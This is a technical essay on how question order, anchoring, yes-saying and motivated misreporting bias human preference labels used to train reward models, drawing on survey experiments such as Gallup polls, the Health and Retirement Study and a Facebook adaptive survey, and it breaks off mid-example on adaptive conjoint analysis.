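*Drift* is a change over a session that would occur whatever the earlier items were, such as a labeler becoming stricter, more practiced or more tired. *Contrast and assimilation* depend on what the last few items were like, as when a mediocre answer looks good after a terrible one. Earlier queries can also change *which considerations come to mind*. A labeler who has just checked two medical answers for factual errors may keep looking for errors in the next pair, where tone would otherwise have decided the choice. Because a selection rule chooses the items, it has far more influence on contrast, assimilation and which considerations come to mind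 than on drift.

Opinion polls show how hard it is to predict whether people will contrast or assimilate. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and varied which name came first. Clinton got 50% when he came first and 57% when he followed Gore, while Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% when he followed Clinton. The gap between them shrank from 18 points when each was rated first to 3 when each was rated second, which is assimilation. In a similar Gallup poll about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole two years earlier, the gap grew from 19 points to 31, which is contrast. Both polls paired two leaders of the same party, so the design did not indicate which effect would occur.

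An earlier question can have a much larger effect when it changes which considerations people have in mind. In a 1948 experiment by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, 37% of Americans agreed that the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. When a question about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union came first, 73% agreed. That is a shift of 1.5 on the reward-gap scale, compared with about 0.3 for Clinton or Gore. The usual explanation is that the earlier question made people think about fair exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues explain labelers' constructed preferences in a similar way.

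The same thing can happen within one query if labelers make several judgments. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026), a paper on consumer reviews, cites evidence that people give higher overall scores when they rate first than when they evaluate the details first. Labelers who judge accuracy and tone before making an overall choice may therefore choose differently from labelers who make only the overall choice.

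### Drift over a session

A labeler's accuracy can change a great deal within an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowd workers who each identified the object in 200 small images. Average accuracy was 94.9%. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. This second worker passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers chose these two workers because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

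The average change may be small. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck and colleagues, 2024) reported the decline in hateful and offensive labels over a session, mentioned earlier as possible evidence of fatigue. In his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), Beck describes the decline as statistically significant but small.

Sometimes an annotator's answers shift abruptly between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrastive phrasings in research papers were annoying. One marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, such a change raises the rate for every group of papers alike, so it affects comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves.

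An adaptive query order can make a change in the labeler's standards coincide with a change in content. Suppose the program selects pairs with broad differences on Monday and close pairs on Tuesday, and the labeler's idea of a good answer changes overnight. Training may then fit the reward model as if the content had caused the resulting change in the labeler's choices.

### Carryover from one label to the next

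Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carryover in datasets that crowd workers had already labeled. They fitted the regression

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1Y_{t-1}+\beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t+\eta$$

where Y<sub>t</sub> is a worker's answer to the current item, Y<sub>t−1</sub> is the same worker's previous answer, Gold is a reference answer and η is random noise. If workers judge every item on its own merits, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that the answer moves toward the previous one, and a negative β₁ means that it moves away. For yes/no tasks they used the logistic version, so those coefficients are shifts in log-odds.

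| Task | Type of answer | β₁ among the better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second text follow from the first? | yes or no | −0.169 |
| Which of two events happened first? | one of two | −0.567 |
| How strong is each emotion in a headline? | 0 to 100 | −0.01, not significant |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 0 to 100 | +0.030 |

The task about events is closest to a comparison query, because workers picked one of two options, and it has the largest effect. A coefficient of −0.567 lowers a 50% chance of giving a particular answer to 36% if the worker gave that answer last time. Across all workers, the coefficient was +0.198, perhaps because some gave every item the same label.

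Contrast and the gambler's fallacy fit the negative coefficients equally well as explanations. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical outcomes makes a different one more likely, so a labeler with this habit might avoid choosing the left output three times in a row. Randomly placing outputs on the left or right would turn that habit into noise, but it would not reduce contrast effects, which depend on the outputs' content.

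In the translation data, at least 15 workers scored each set of 100 sentence pairs in the same order. A translation that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, than one that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could raise or lower a system's scores by always placing its output after a good or bad translation.

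The positive carryover could reflect assimilation, anchoring on the previous score, or slow changes in a worker's leniency, which also make neighboring scores alike. Individual mood changes should mostly cancel across 15 people, so the remaining 0.12 suggests that much of the effect comes from the items. The coefficient of 0.030 may be too low because the reference answer for this task was an average over workers who had all seen the same sequence, so the regression would treat any shift they shared as real quality.

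Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker. In their data, the random arrangement of translation systems should keep each system's average score unbiased, but the scores of individual sentences remain biased. A reward model learns from individual items, so it is exposed to this bias in individual scores.

Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, deliberately varied the order in which 1,007 labelers saw 20 tweets, which they classified as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some labelers saw milder tweets before a middle group of tweets, and others saw more hateful ones first. Labelers marked the middle group as hate speech 51% of the time after the milder tweets and 33% of the time after the more hateful ones, a difference of 0.75 in log-odds. Both sets of labelers saw the middle tweets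 second, so drift is an unlikely explanation.

The result looks like a contrast effect, and Beck calls it initial evidence of one. But the reported percentages come without group sizes or a significance test. No comparison group started with the middle tweets, so it is unclear whether the mild tweets raised the rate or the hateful ones lowered it. Labelers may also have tried to use each category a plausible number of times, which would produce the same pattern.

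Earlier items do not always affect later answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested entries in tables of company emissions. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens did not affect how people handled the next seven. People could check the suggestions against the correct values, which leaves less room for first impressions to matter than a question of taste does.

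How closely two items are related may determine whether the judgment of one shifts away from the other (contrast) or toward it (assimilation). *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) examined how people judge the importance of a highlighted word. Unrelated neighbors tended to push the judgment away from their own importance, but a left-hand neighbor that formed a common phrase with the word pulled it closer. The words appeared side by side on one screen, so the result is only suggestive for successive queries. Adaptive selection often puts related items next to each other, which on this evidence would favor assimilation. But the psychologists cited in the same paper connect attention to detail with contrast, and people need that attention to judge close pairs, so a developer would have to test which effect is stronger.

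### What a comparison cancels

Most of the labeling evidence concerns items judged one at a time. Comparison queries remove part of the problem automatically. If an excellent answer makes the next two outputs both seem worse by k, then

$$(\theta_A-k)-(\theta_B-k)=\theta_A-\theta_B$$

and the choice doesn't change. The same goes for a labeler who becomes stricter over the day. The 18-point difference for hateful tweets therefore can't serve as an estimate for comparisons of AI outputs.

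If an earlier query changes how much weight a respondent gives each quality, the change does not cancel out when they compare two outputs. Suppose output A is two units more accurate than B, B is two units warmer than A, and the respondent gives both qualities a weight of 1, so the pair is tied. If the previous query drew attention to accuracy and raised its weight to 1.2, A leads by 0.4 and the respondent chooses it 60% of the time. If the outputs differ by only 0.1 on each quality, the same change gives A a lead of 0.02, and the pair remains nearly tied.

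When respondents' attention changes, the push on their answers grows with the contrast in features, so the program learns an accuracy weight of 1.2 from either pair. A large contrast dilutes the effect of a constant push on the learned weights, but it gives no protection here. D-optimal designs, which favor contrasting features, therefore remain fully exposed to changes in attention.

Market researchers have observed such changes in actual comparisons. *Choice in Context* (Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, 1992) showed that earlier choices affect what people regard as a good trade. People are more willing to pay a given price for extra quality if they have just considered options where it was more expensive than if they have seen it sold for less. With chatbot answers, the trade might be between more detail and extra length. A selection rule that varies the exchange rate between two attributes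 to find a person's indifference point may shift that point as it searches.

People's choices between AI outputs are inconsistent enough that earlier queries could affect them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat earlier comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, with their first choices hidden. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks one of two responses 80% of the time would also match their own earlier choice 68% of the time. The researchers tested their models only on pairs in which people had called one response "much better", because the "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent. The repeat test measures inconsistency from every source, including random noise, so it does not show how much query order contributed.

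A developer can switch carryover on or off for an AI judge by keeping its earlier answers in the prompt or leaving them out. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) does this, though for ratings of how outcomes feel. A language model rates each outcome in a separate prompt, then rates the outcomes in sequence with its earlier ratings still in the prompt. A difference between the two sets of ratings would show that the history affects the answers. The researchers also show all the outcomes together, but warn that this changes the answer format as well as the context.

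### A computed question order on Facebook

The closest direct study is *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for asking each survey respondent fewer questions and predicting their other answers. The model describes each respondent by a short list of numbers u, four in the main analysis, and each question by a list v of the same length. It predicts an answer by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. In American political surveys, the first number mostly captured partisanship, so an answer about repealing the Affordable Care Act helped predict many others.

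The selection rule tracks how precisely the program knows u. If Λ is the precision matrix (the inverse of the variances and covariances) and α is the precision of a single answer, then asking question j changes it to

$$\Lambda_{\text{new}}=\Lambda+\alpha\,v_jv_j^{\top}$$

The rule picks the question that minimizes the sum of the remaining variances, which is the trace of the inverse of Λ<sub>new</sub>. Suppose there are two dimensions with variances of 4 and 1, α is 1, and each available question measures one dimension with a loading of 1. A question about the first dimension leaves a total variance of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, while one about the second leaves 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the rule picks the first. The next question is then about the second dimension, because it leaves a total of 1.3, while another question about the first would leave 1.44.

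The answers never enter this calculation, so the rule gives everyone the same order. Zhang and colleagues also built a version for yes/no and ranked answers in which each person's replies do affect the next question. They tested that version only by replaying existing surveys. People had answered those surveys in some other order, so the replay can't include the effects that the new order would have on their answers.

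In simulations with the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of 64,600 Americans, five questions chosen by the fixed-order rule predicted the held-out answers as well as ten chosen at random. The researchers then ran a live test on Facebook with three groups of about 4,200 people each. The groups got the questions in the computed order, a random order, or an order written by a survey expert. After one question, the computed order had reduced prediction error more than the others on some of the remaining questions. By five questions, this advantage had begun to shrink.

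The computed order also caused more people to quit the survey. Three of its first four questions were among the five that its respondents skipped most, probably because informative questions tend to be controversial. A labeling project that opens with its most contested pairs could have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much question order changed answers in an earlier Facebook survey, in which 11,793 people received 53 questions in random order. They fitted a regression for each question to compare answers at the start and end of the survey. The largest shift was about 0.3 standard deviations. They used only completed surveys, about 30% of the total, so that dropouts could not distort the comparison.

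A second regression tested whether each question affected answers to the next one. About 10% of the possible question pairs showed an effect, usually below 0.2 standard deviations. The pattern was fragile and changed when the researchers switched between pairs starting at odd and even positions. In the live test, the computed and expert orders both shifted average answers relative to the random order, by no more than about 0.3.

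Zhang and colleagues call these effects small because they want to predict individual answers. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations adds 9% of the answers' variance (0.3² = 0.09) to the squared error, and better questions can easily reduce the squared error by more than that.

The same shift is more serious for a reward model. On an evenly split yes/no question, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations turns 50% into 65%. Even a shift of 0.2 standard deviations turns 50% into 60%, the same result as a push of 0.4. A reward model also pools many people's answers, and in an average over 4,224 people, a bias of 0.3 standard deviations is nearly 20 times the standard error.

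These figures may not apply to AI outputs. Facebook's users could draw on their own experience of the product and the company, and they answered varied questions, so neighboring ones often had little in common. Labelers see hundreds of similar items and often form a preference on the spot, which suggests larger order effects. But they have both texts in front of them, and a comparison cancels any shift that affects both equally. Eckman and colleagues report that survey researchers have not widely adopted methods like this one, partly because of concerns about order effects. The Facebook results address that concern for one survey with one fixed order.

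### The same opinions on different paths

When queries are asked in random order, each query is unrelated to the one before it, so contexts that favor an option and contexts that hurt it balance out over many answers. They may not balance out in an adaptive order, because the context depends on earlier answers.

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical tastes, and both find a 300-word answer exactly as good as a 100-word one. Suppose also that a contrast effect changes how they judge the longer answer. It gains 0.4 after a query with two very long outputs, because it looks moderate by comparison, and loses 0.4 after a query with two very short outputs, because it looks wordy.

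1. The program shows both of them a 400-word and a 200-word answer, which they also like equally. By chance, Ana picks the longer one and Ben the shorter one.
2. To follow up, it compares 500 with 700 words for Ana, and 50 with 80 words for Ben.
3. It then shows both of them the pair with 300 and 100 words.

Ana now picks the longer answer 60% of the time and Ben 40%. If many people follow each path, the program estimates a gap of +0.4 for those on Ana's and −0.4 for those on Ben's. A personalized reward model would record a difference in taste that doesn't exist. The first and third answers would also agree 60% of the time, which would look like confirmation even though the first was a coin flip. With random queries in the second step, very long and very short outputs would come up equally often, and both groups would pick the longer answer half the time.

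If the program trains a single reward model for everyone, all labelers can end up on the same path. Once the pooled answers favor length, even by accident, the program may show everyone long outputs. All labelers then see the 300-word answer after long outputs, and 60% choose it. Similarly, in the translation data, the pooled answers of 15 workers who saw the same sequence kept most of the bias found in a single worker's answers.

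Distributing the queries among many labelers only partly limits the influence of earlier queries. Consecutive queries may go to different labelers, so a labeler may not see the exact sequence the program chose. But if the whole batch consists of long outputs, every labeler still compares one pair of long outputs after another.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* states that if some rater states, such as stress, are persistently more common and push answers in one direction, averaging does not remove their influence, even when the raters are independent of one another. A query selection rule can likewise make certain contexts persistently more common. Outsiders usually can't check for this afterwards, because preference datasets rarely include what each rater saw before each answer.

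How closely similar items bunch together depends on the selection rule. The rule used on Facebook tends to change topics once it has enough information about the last one, as in the two-dimensional example, though its ten-question surveys included several questions each on immigration, abortion and the environment. A rule that keeps returning to an unresolved near-tie bunches similar items much more. Beck concludes that developers have to weigh the expected bias from a nonrandom order against the savings from active learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking an occasional random question could reduce order effects if they prove large.

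### When similar queries in a row help

Bunching also helps by keeping the labeler's standard of judgment steady. People need time to settle on a standard. Among the good workers in the translation data, the influence of the previous score fell from 0.044 in the first third of the set to 0.015 in the last. A labeler who compares ten answers to one prompt in a row has to understand the prompt only once and can apply the same idea of "better" throughout. If the program scatters those comparisons among poems and tax questions, the labeler's idea of "better" may change each time.

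Suppose that in a random order, context pushes a tied pair up by 0.4 half of the time and down by 0.4 the other half. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the estimate stays centered on zero, and the program needs only about 8% more answers to reach the same precision as it would without any push. With pushes of 1.5, as large as the one in the 1948 experiment, it needs 2.8 times as many answers as it would without any push. A steady context would avoid the need for extra answers, but if it pushes by 0.4, the estimate will be wrong by 0.4 however many answers are collected.

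Bunching therefore makes most sense when context has a strong effect and the developer can choose a context that doesn't favor either output. It also suits a program that only needs to rank outputs within a block. If a run of medical questions leads labelers to weigh accuracy at 1.2 instead of 1, they will apply that weight to every answer in the run. But if the reward model combines that block with a run of casual conversations in which the same people weighed accuracy at 0.8, it would learn that accuracy matters more in medicine. That may be what the labelers believe, or it may be an effect of seeing the medical questions together. Showing some of the same pairs outside their block would help distinguish these explanations.

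## Agreement bias and anchoring in follow-up questions

A follow-up question often includes a statement, an amount or the program's guess at the answer. Respondents may agree with it because agreeing is easy, which is called *acquiescence*. They may also shift their own judgment toward it, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

Survey researchers measure acquiescence by asking some people whether they agree with a statement and others whether they agree with its opposite. In a 2010 review, Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser reported that, across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. This difference amounts to a shift of about 0.2, on the scale of the reward gap, toward whichever view the question states. Some respondents agree out of politeness, or because they assume the researcher believes the statement. Others satisfice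 by ending their search for reasons early, and because people tend to look first for reasons a claim is true, they end up agreeing.

Asking people to choose between two outputs mostly removes agreement bias, because "Which is better?" can't be answered "yes." An agreeable person may instead click the first output that seems acceptable, but placing the outputs randomly balances out this position effect.

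### Yes/no ratings of a single output

Acquiescence returns when developers ask about one output at a time, as with "Is this answer helpful?" Suppose that 80% of careful raters would approve of answer A and 20% would approve of B. If acquiescence changes a tenth of the "no" answers to "yes", the rates rise to 82% and 28%. The ranking stays the same, but the difference in log-odds shrinks from 2.8 to 2.5.

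The ranking can change if some raters acquiesce more than others. Suppose A and B each deserve approval from half of all raters, but B happens to be shown to raters who turn 30% of their "no" answers into "yes". B's approval rate rises to 65%, and its fitted score is 0.6 higher than A's. When the same person compares both outputs, a general readiness to approve cancels out.

AI judges do not share a common tendency to say yes. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 37,975 question variants, mostly about legal texts, and found that language models leaned toward "no" in English. Braun objects that an earlier test by Tjuatja and colleagues used only 176 questions for this effect, many of which included phrases like "wouldn't you say" that make the meaning of "yes" unclear.

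*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favor "yes" and others strongly favor "no". To expose this bias, the paper calculates accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then reports the lower figure. A judge with accuracies of 98% and 60% would therefore score 60%, rather than the average of 79%.

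### Suggestions and pre-filled labels

Agreement bias can be stronger when the screen shows an AI model's preferred answer. A developer might ask "The model thinks A is better. Do you agree?" or select A in advance and let the labeler change it. Repeated surveys have a similar problem. Eckman and colleagues report that people who are reminded of their answer from an earlier interview tend to say that it still applies.

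Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions with 410 labelers. The main task was to mark themes such as vaccine hesitancy in 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Some labelers saw no suggestions. Some saw a list of labels suggested by a language model, with or without a note that they came from AI. Others saw the suggested labels already highlighted. Five people labeled each excerpt under each condition.

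The suggestions significantly changed the distribution of labels, moving the majority labels toward the AI's. They also made labelers more confident. Labelers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 with a list from GPT-4, though part of the extra time may have gone to a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The failure rate on comprehension checks did not change significantly, so such checks would not have revealed the influence.

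When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, the language models' measured performance improved, but labels influenced by a model's suggestions are not independent evidence of that model's accuracy. The improvement does not prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective and a suggestion may have reminded someone of a theme they had missed.

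In *Bias in the Loop*, the study of company emissions tables mentioned earlier, 2,784 people each checked ten suggested entries, and the researchers controlled which ones were wrong. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not have to. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude toward AI, measured beforehand in a separate survey. Skeptics caught more errors, while people who favored automation relied too much on the suggestions.

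Suggestions may influence labelers more on questions of taste, which have no correct value to look up. Neither study tested this or selected items adaptively.

Displaying the model's guess is riskier under adaptive selection, because many selection rules choose pairs for which the predicted probability is close to 50%. Suppose two outputs are equally good, but the model gives A a 52% chance of winning and labelers see A marked as the predicted winner. If 20% of labelers accept the guess and the rest split evenly, A wins 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then 0.4, five times the gap the model predicted.

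### Unfolding brackets

The best-studied adaptive questions in surveys concern money. Many people will not or cannot state the value of their savings but will say whether it is above a given amount. An interviewer might ask "Would it amount to $25,000 or more?", follow a "yes" with "$100,000 or more?", and continue until the answers narrow the value to a range. In this method, called *unfolding brackets*, each question depends on the previous answer. The first amount is the *entry point*.

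Hurd (1997, *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*) analyzed an experiment from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. In 1996, the survey asked people about the value of their homes, starting from a randomly chosen amount of $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. It also randomly assigned one of three wordings: "more than" the amount, the amount "or more", or a balanced question that asked whether the value was less or more.

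In each household, the person who knew most about its finances had estimated the home's value earlier in the interview. The entry point had no consistent effect on these people's answers, but it did affect their spouses' answers. With the "or more" wording, about 50% of the spouses put the value below $100,000 when the entry point was $50,000, compared with about 38% when it was $150,000.

The wording had a separate effect. Compared with the balanced question, "or more" reduced the share of homes placed below a given amount by about 6 percentage points, and "more than" reduced it by about 2. Spouses who got the balanced question still showed anchoring, with an estimated median of about $90,000 for the two lower entry points and $100,000 for the highest.

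Hurd (1999) concluded in *Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Measuring Assets in Household Surveys* that bracket questions can interact with agreement bias and anchoring to distort estimates of people's wealth. The one-sided wordings drew many more "yes" answers from the spouses but hardly affected the people who knew the finances. These results fit the pattern for close pairs, where people without a settled answer are easiest to influence.

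The shifts can be larger for amounts that few people track. In *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998) studied a 1995 experiment that asked Americans over 70 and their spouses about their monthly spending. The median was $886 when the entry point was $500 and $1,455 when it was $5,000. The paper opens with Daniel Kahneman's remark that "Collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent."

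Optimizing the questions can create a false trend. Between the first two waves of the Health and Retirement Study, its designers changed many of the bracket amounts to make them more informative. For checking and savings accounts, the entry point rose from $5,000 to $50,000. The median among people who gave an exact figure stayed at $5,000, while the median among those who answered bracket questions doubled to $10,000.

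Hurd attributes much of the increase to anchoring, although the mix of people who needed brackets may also have changed. He recommends random entry points as the only reliable way to separate the two explanations. A developer who changes the selection rule between two rounds of labeling could similarly be unsure whether preferences had changed.

### Separating anchoring from yes-saying

A high entry point might raise the estimates because it pulls people's judgments upward or because people tend to say yes. *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data* (Van Soest and Hurd, 2004) used the spending experiment to separate these explanations by comparing how three possible errors would affect the answers.

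The simplest model of anchoring assumes that people move their estimate Y part of the way toward the entry point E:

$$Y^*=(1-\alpha)Y+\alpha E$$

Anchoring changes later answers but not the first one, because the estimate stays on the same side of the entry point E. Suppose someone spends $800 a month and the entry point is $2,000. They correctly answer "no" to "$2,000 or more?" With an anchoring weight of α = 0.36, a value from a study of what people would pay for cleaner water, their estimate moves to $1,232. They then wrongly answer "yes" to "$1,000 or more?"

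*Gating* is a different kind of anchoring error, in which people misjudge whether their own value is above or below the amount asked about. Errors occur in both directions, so they make the rarer answer more common. Too many people say "no" at a low entry point, and too many say "yes" at a high one. Yes-saying, by contrast, produces extra "yes" answers at every entry point.

To test for these errors, van Soest and Hurd needed estimates that relied less on brackets. Three of the seven randomly assigned groups first got an open question about their spending, and the other four got only bracket questions. About two-thirds of the people who got the open question gave an amount, and the rest then got bracket questions. If everyone answered correctly, the share of people below any amount should be about the same with either method. The researchers used only each person's first bracket answer, which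 the simplest kind of anchoring cannot affect.

| Monthly spending below | Open question first | Brackets from the start | Difference | Difference predicted by yes-saying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 18% | 17% | 1 point | 2 points |
| $1,000 | 49% | 42% | 7 points | 6 points |
| $2,000 | 79% | 70% | 9 points | 10 points |

The difference grows with the amount because only people whose correct answer is "no" can give a false "yes". Few people spend less than $500, so few can make the error at that entry point. To estimate the size of each effect, van Soest and Hurd let a be the share of people who always say yes and g the chance that anyone else answers wrongly:

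$$P(\text{yes}\mid Y<E)=a+(1-a)g$$

$$P(\text{no}\mid Y\ge E)=(1-a)g$$

They estimated a at 17.0% and g at 1.8%, each with a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. A model with only yes-saying fitted the data almost as well as one with both errors, while a model with only gating fitted much worse.

This conclusion assumes that people answered the open question correctly. The 1998 paper gives reason to doubt this, because the median open answer was $1,000, compared with $1,224 in a detailed national survey of household spending. If people understated their spending there, the estimate of 17% is too high. However, the comparison is rough because the national survey included more single people and may have defined spending differently.

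*Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* (Van Soest and Hurd, 2004) drops the assumption that yes-saying is equally likely at every distance from the entry point. At an entry point of $1,000, the two methods differed by 10 percentage points among people with middle incomes, many of whom spend about that much, but by only 4 points among people with lower or higher incomes.

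The new model adds a nonnegative amount to a person's spending (on a log scale) before comparing it with the entry point, much as the push b adds to a reward gap. At amounts of $2,000 to $3,000, the model predicted a bias of about 10 percentage points for a typical woman with a poor memory and 5 or 6 points for a similar woman with a good memory. Better memory was associated with less yes-saying in both 2004 papers, but their results for education and financial knowledge conflicted.

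### A halving sequence without contradictions

An invented example separates the effect of yes-saying from the effect of adapting the questions. Suppose the true value is 5 on a scale from 0 to 16, and 10% of true "no" answers become "yes". The program asks three questions, each of which halves the remaining range, and then takes the midpoint of what is left as its estimate. If every answer is correct, the respondent says no to "Is it 8 or more?", yes to "Is it 4 or more?" and no to "Is it 6 or more?". This leaves the range from 4 to 6, so the estimate is 5.

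If the first answer is correctly "no", the average final estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2. If it is wrongly "yes", the program next asks about 12 and then about 10 or 14, and the average is 9.6. The overall average is

$$0.9\times5.2+0.1\times9.6=5.64$$

Suppose the program instead asks about all seven even numbers from 2 to 14 regardless of the answers, counts the "yes" answers, doubles the count and adds 1. Correct answers give two yeses and an estimate of 5. The other five correct answers are "no", and yes-saying changes half of one of them to "yes" on average, which raises the average estimate to 6.0. This bias of 1.0 is larger than the halving sequence's 0.64, partly because the fixed list has more answers that yes-saying can change.

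However, the fixed list can expose the error. Someone who answers "no" to "6 or more" but "yes" to "10 or more" has contradicted themselves, and about 34% of respondents would do so in this example. An analyst who knows that errors only turn "no" into "yes" can use the lowest "no" instead of counting yeses, which reduces the average estimate to 5.22.

Halving never produces a contradiction because each new question lies within the range left by the earlier answers. A person who wrongly says "yes" to 8 is never asked about 6. Adaptive questioning can therefore hide agreement bias without increasing it.

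The fixed list's advantage depends on where the errors occur. If they cluster near the true value, as the second van Soest and Hurd paper suggests, the error rate might be 20% at 6, 5% at 8 and zero above that. Halving then gives an average of 5.58, slightly worse than the 5.50 from counting yeses. Only 4% of respondents to the full list would contradict themselves, so even the full list would reveal few of the errors.

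Similar sequences can occur in preference learning. A program might place a new output in a ranked list by comparing it with the middle item, then with the middle item of the upper or lower half, depending on the answer. The rater chooses between two outputs instead of answering yes or no, but if the new output always appears first, a bias toward the first option acts like agreement bias. It won't show up as contradictory answers, because the program skips the comparisons that could conflict with earlier ones.

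### Learning which answer brings more work

*Motivated misreporting* is survey researchers' term for giving a false answer to avoid follow-up questions. A survey might ask whether someone bought a coat last month and follow a "yes" with questions about its price, the store and the method of payment. After a few such rounds, a respondent who bought shoes may say they didn't.

One way to detect whether respondents say "no" to avoid follow-up questions is to compare two formats. In the interleaved format, each "yes" leads immediately to its follow-ups. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks all the yes/no questions first, so respondents do not yet know that a "yes" leads to more questions. Respondents usually say "yes" more often in the grouped format.

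Acquiescence could also explain those extra yeses. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues tested this in 2014 by linking answers from a telephone survey to administrative records. They found strong support for motivated misreporting and less for acquiescence. The grouped format also gave more accurate answers. However, the effect did not always appear.

Several feedback designs create the same incentive:

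- Labelers must explain a choice of "much better" but not one of "slightly better".
- Labelers who flag an answer as harmful have to fill in a form.
- Labelers who reject both outputs have to write a better one.
- Labelers who disagree with a suggested choice have to correct it.

Labelers are especially likely to underreport disagreement with a suggested label, because acquiescence, anchoring and the wish to avoid work all favor accepting it. In the coat survey, acquiescence raises the number of yeses and motivated misreporting lowers it, so the two partly cancel out. With suggested labels, both increase acceptance. If a model is right 80% of the time and labelers accept a third of its wrong suggestions, its measured accuracy rises to 87%.

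An adaptive program can create this incentive even without an explicit follow-up form. If it stops once it is confident, as the stopping rule by Bıyık and colleagues does in effect, a user may learn that consistent answers end the session sooner. If "about equal" usually brings another similar pair, a tired labeler may avoid that button. A worker who earns a fixed amount per query has the opposite incentive, because answers that keep the model uncertain bring more work. These predictions are based on the incentives, and no study has measured the effects in adaptive comparison queries.

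### Which remedies work

Replacing a yes/no question with a choice is the best remedy for acquiescence because it leaves no statement to agree with. Developers can change "Is A better than B?" to "Which is better, A or B?" and randomize the order. This works equally well when a program chooses questions adaptively, since it changes how each question is asked but not which question comes next. Both 2004 papers recommend neutral wording for bracket questions, and later waves of the Health and Retirement Study adopted it. Hurd's results show that anchoring remains even with neutral wording, so later answers in a sequence can still be biased.

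If a developer has to keep yes/no questions, reversing half of them reduces the bias but may not remove it. In the halving example, "less than" questions with the same error rate give an average estimate of 4.78, compared with 5.64 for "or more" questions. The average of the two is 5.21, still above the true value of 5, because there is more room for errors above 5 than below it. The developer can still detect the bias by comparing the estimates from the two wordings. If an AI judge has no memory of earlier queries, the developer can also ask it both "Is A better?" and "Is B better?", and two yeses show that its answers are inconsistent.

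Random starting points mainly help measure anchoring. They spread its effect over several amounts, but the average may still be too high or too low, and people who tend to agree will say yes from any starting point. Randomizing limits adaptive selection only slightly because only the first question has to be random. In the halving example, a program could start at 6, 8 or 10 and still narrow the range after every answer. If the final estimates differ by starting point, the developer can include that effect in the model.

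Hiding the model's guess removes the suggestion. The usual argument for showing the guess is that it speeds up labeling, and Eckman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suggested labels made the work more efficient. Schroeder and colleagues found no such gain for a subjective task, so the case for showing a guess about a close pair is weak. A developer who needs the labeler's reaction to the guess can reveal it after recording an independent choice.

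Other ways of limiting overreliance look less promising. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* did not help consistently. People who are skeptical of AI might catch more factual errors, but hiring more of them would also change whose preferences the reward model learns on questions of taste.

Asking all the first questions before any follow-up is the most direct remedy for motivated misreporting, but it is harder to combine with adaptive selection. A developer can collect 20 choices and then ask for reasons, as long as the program does not need the reasons to pick the next pair. Labelers will have to reread the outputs, and by the second batch they will expect the follow-ups. Even then, they have no incentive to misreport if the program selects which choices they must explain at random, instead of by what they chose. Similarly, if the number of queries per session is fixed, a labeler's answers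 can affect which pair comes next without changing how much work remains.

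## When answer errors steer the choice of the next query

Even a labeler with no reason to misreport makes errors, and each error can affect which query comes next. Market researchers have long documented the resulting endogeneity bias in a popular questionnaire method that chose questions based on the respondent's earlier answers.

Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) estimates how much a person values each feature of a product from their judgments about whole products. The respondent first says how important each feature is, then sees pairs of products and rates on a numerical scale how much better one is than the other. After each rating, the program re-estimates the feature weights and looks for a new pair with nearly equal predicted value, a practice called utility balance. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, John Hauser and Olivier Toubia report that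 ACA accounted for 37% of its publisher's sales in 2001. Its way of choosing questions had not changed since programmers wrote it for the Apple II in the late 1970s.

### Two features and one unlucky answer

Hauser and Toubia explain the bias with a product that has two optional features. In an example of their model with numbers invented here, the product is a laptop bag, and the respondent values a pocket at 60 and a handle at 50. The error in the first answer is +20 or −20 with equal probability, and later errors average zero.

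1. The program asks how much better a bag with only the pocket is than a bag with only the handle. The true answer is 10, so the respondent says 30 or −10.
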